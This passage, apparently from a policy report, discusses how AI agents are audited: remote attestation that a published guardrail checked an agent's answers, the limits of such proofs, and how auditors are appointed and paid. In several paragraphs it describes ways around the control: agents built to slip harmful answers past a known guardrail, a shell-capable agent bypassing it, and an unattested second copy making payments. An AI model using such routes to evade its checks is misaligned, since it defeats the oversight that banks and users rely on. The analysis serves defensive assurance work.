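| Illinois SB 315 | A risk framework and, from 2028, annual audits | Mainly as far as the developer's framework addresses it |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors | No |

The invoice company would learn little about its own routes from an Illinois audit of the developer whose model it uses. If the bank wants to know about those routes, it can require the information by contract.

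### Evidence that a check ran

An outsider may not be able to tell whether a vendor's agent runs the control that the vendor advertises. Remote attestation can provide evidence that it does. The program runs in a protected area of a computer, called an enclave, and the enclave's hardware or cloud platform can sign a statement about that program.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents. The developer loads the enclave with a published guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers. The enclave computes a measurement, a short code that depends on the exact program it has loaded. The developer then adds the agent, which can remain secret. When the agent answers a request, the enclave signs a document containing the measurement and a digest of the request and the answer.

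Let *m* be the measurement in the document and *m*₀ the one that the user computes from the published code. Let *d* be the digest in the document, *x* the request, *r* the answer and *h* the digest function. The user accepts the document only if the signature is genuine and

*m* = *m*₀ and *d* = *h*(*x*, *r*).

In a small set of tests, Jin and colleagues changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the verification caught every attack. Running in the enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and signing took about a tenth of a second. The machine cost about $138 a month instead of $7.50. A company that makes payments could easily afford this, but it might deter someone running a free chatbot.

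The proof covers less if the digest omits the request, as it does in one version Jin and colleagues built. The user can then confirm that the guardrail checked the answer "Yes, pay it" but can't confirm which invoice the agent was asked about. The user also has to trust the cloud provider, which measures the program and protects the signing key.

A genuine proof doesn't show that the guardrail made the right decision. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A dishonest developer can also study the published guardrail and design an agent that gets harmful answers past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the method as proof of safety.

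The proof also doesn't show that the agent had no other route. Suppose a vendor runs the invoice agent in an enclave with a payment control, and runs a second copy outside it with the same bank credential. The second copy could pay anyone without producing a proof, even though every proof from the first copy would be genuine. Even inside the enclave, an agent that can run arbitrary commands may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to add only prompts, which can't run as programs, but an invoice agent that needs a shell couldn't meet that restriction.

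Attestation can still help with part of the route problem. The measured program includes the startup script that sets the enclave's network restrictions, so an expert can check how the enclave's external connections were set up. If the bank also required a valid proof with each payment, much like a grant, the second copy's requests would fail.

### Who appoints and pays the tester

Someone still has to look for the second copy, and the company being tested often chooses and pays that person. Under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result.

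These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But the auditor may still hope to be rehired next year, and a developer that dislikes a critical report can choose another auditor. A company can also influence the result without pressuring anyone, by paying for only two weeks of work or leaving the nightly payment job out of the contract.

The SEC's settlement with Knight created a stronger arrangement. Knight had to hire and pay an independent consultant, but the SEC's staff could reject Knight's choice. The staff also approved the deadline, could ask the consultant about the work, and received the report at the same time as Knight. If Knight thought a recommendation was impractical, it could propose an alternative for the consultant to evaluate. Common Criteria divides the work in a similar way, because a separate evaluation authority can confirm or reject the evaluator's overall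 verdict.

Public funding would free testers from depending on the company's fee, but it wouldn't guarantee their competence. Few people can test advanced AI systems, and the incidents involving Irregular's test environments showed that several developers can depend on the same supplier. A regulator that appoints an independent but inexperienced tester may learn less than a company that hires a good one.

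The invoice company could reasonably pay for the test but give the bank a veto over the tester and the scope. Appointing the tester for three years, and barring the company from ending the appointment over an unwelcome finding, would reduce the pressure on the tester to please the company. The tester should send the full report to the bank and the company at the same time. Customers may have to accept a summary, since the full report could help an attacker, but the summary can still state which effects are protected, when the tests took place and whether any bypass remains open.
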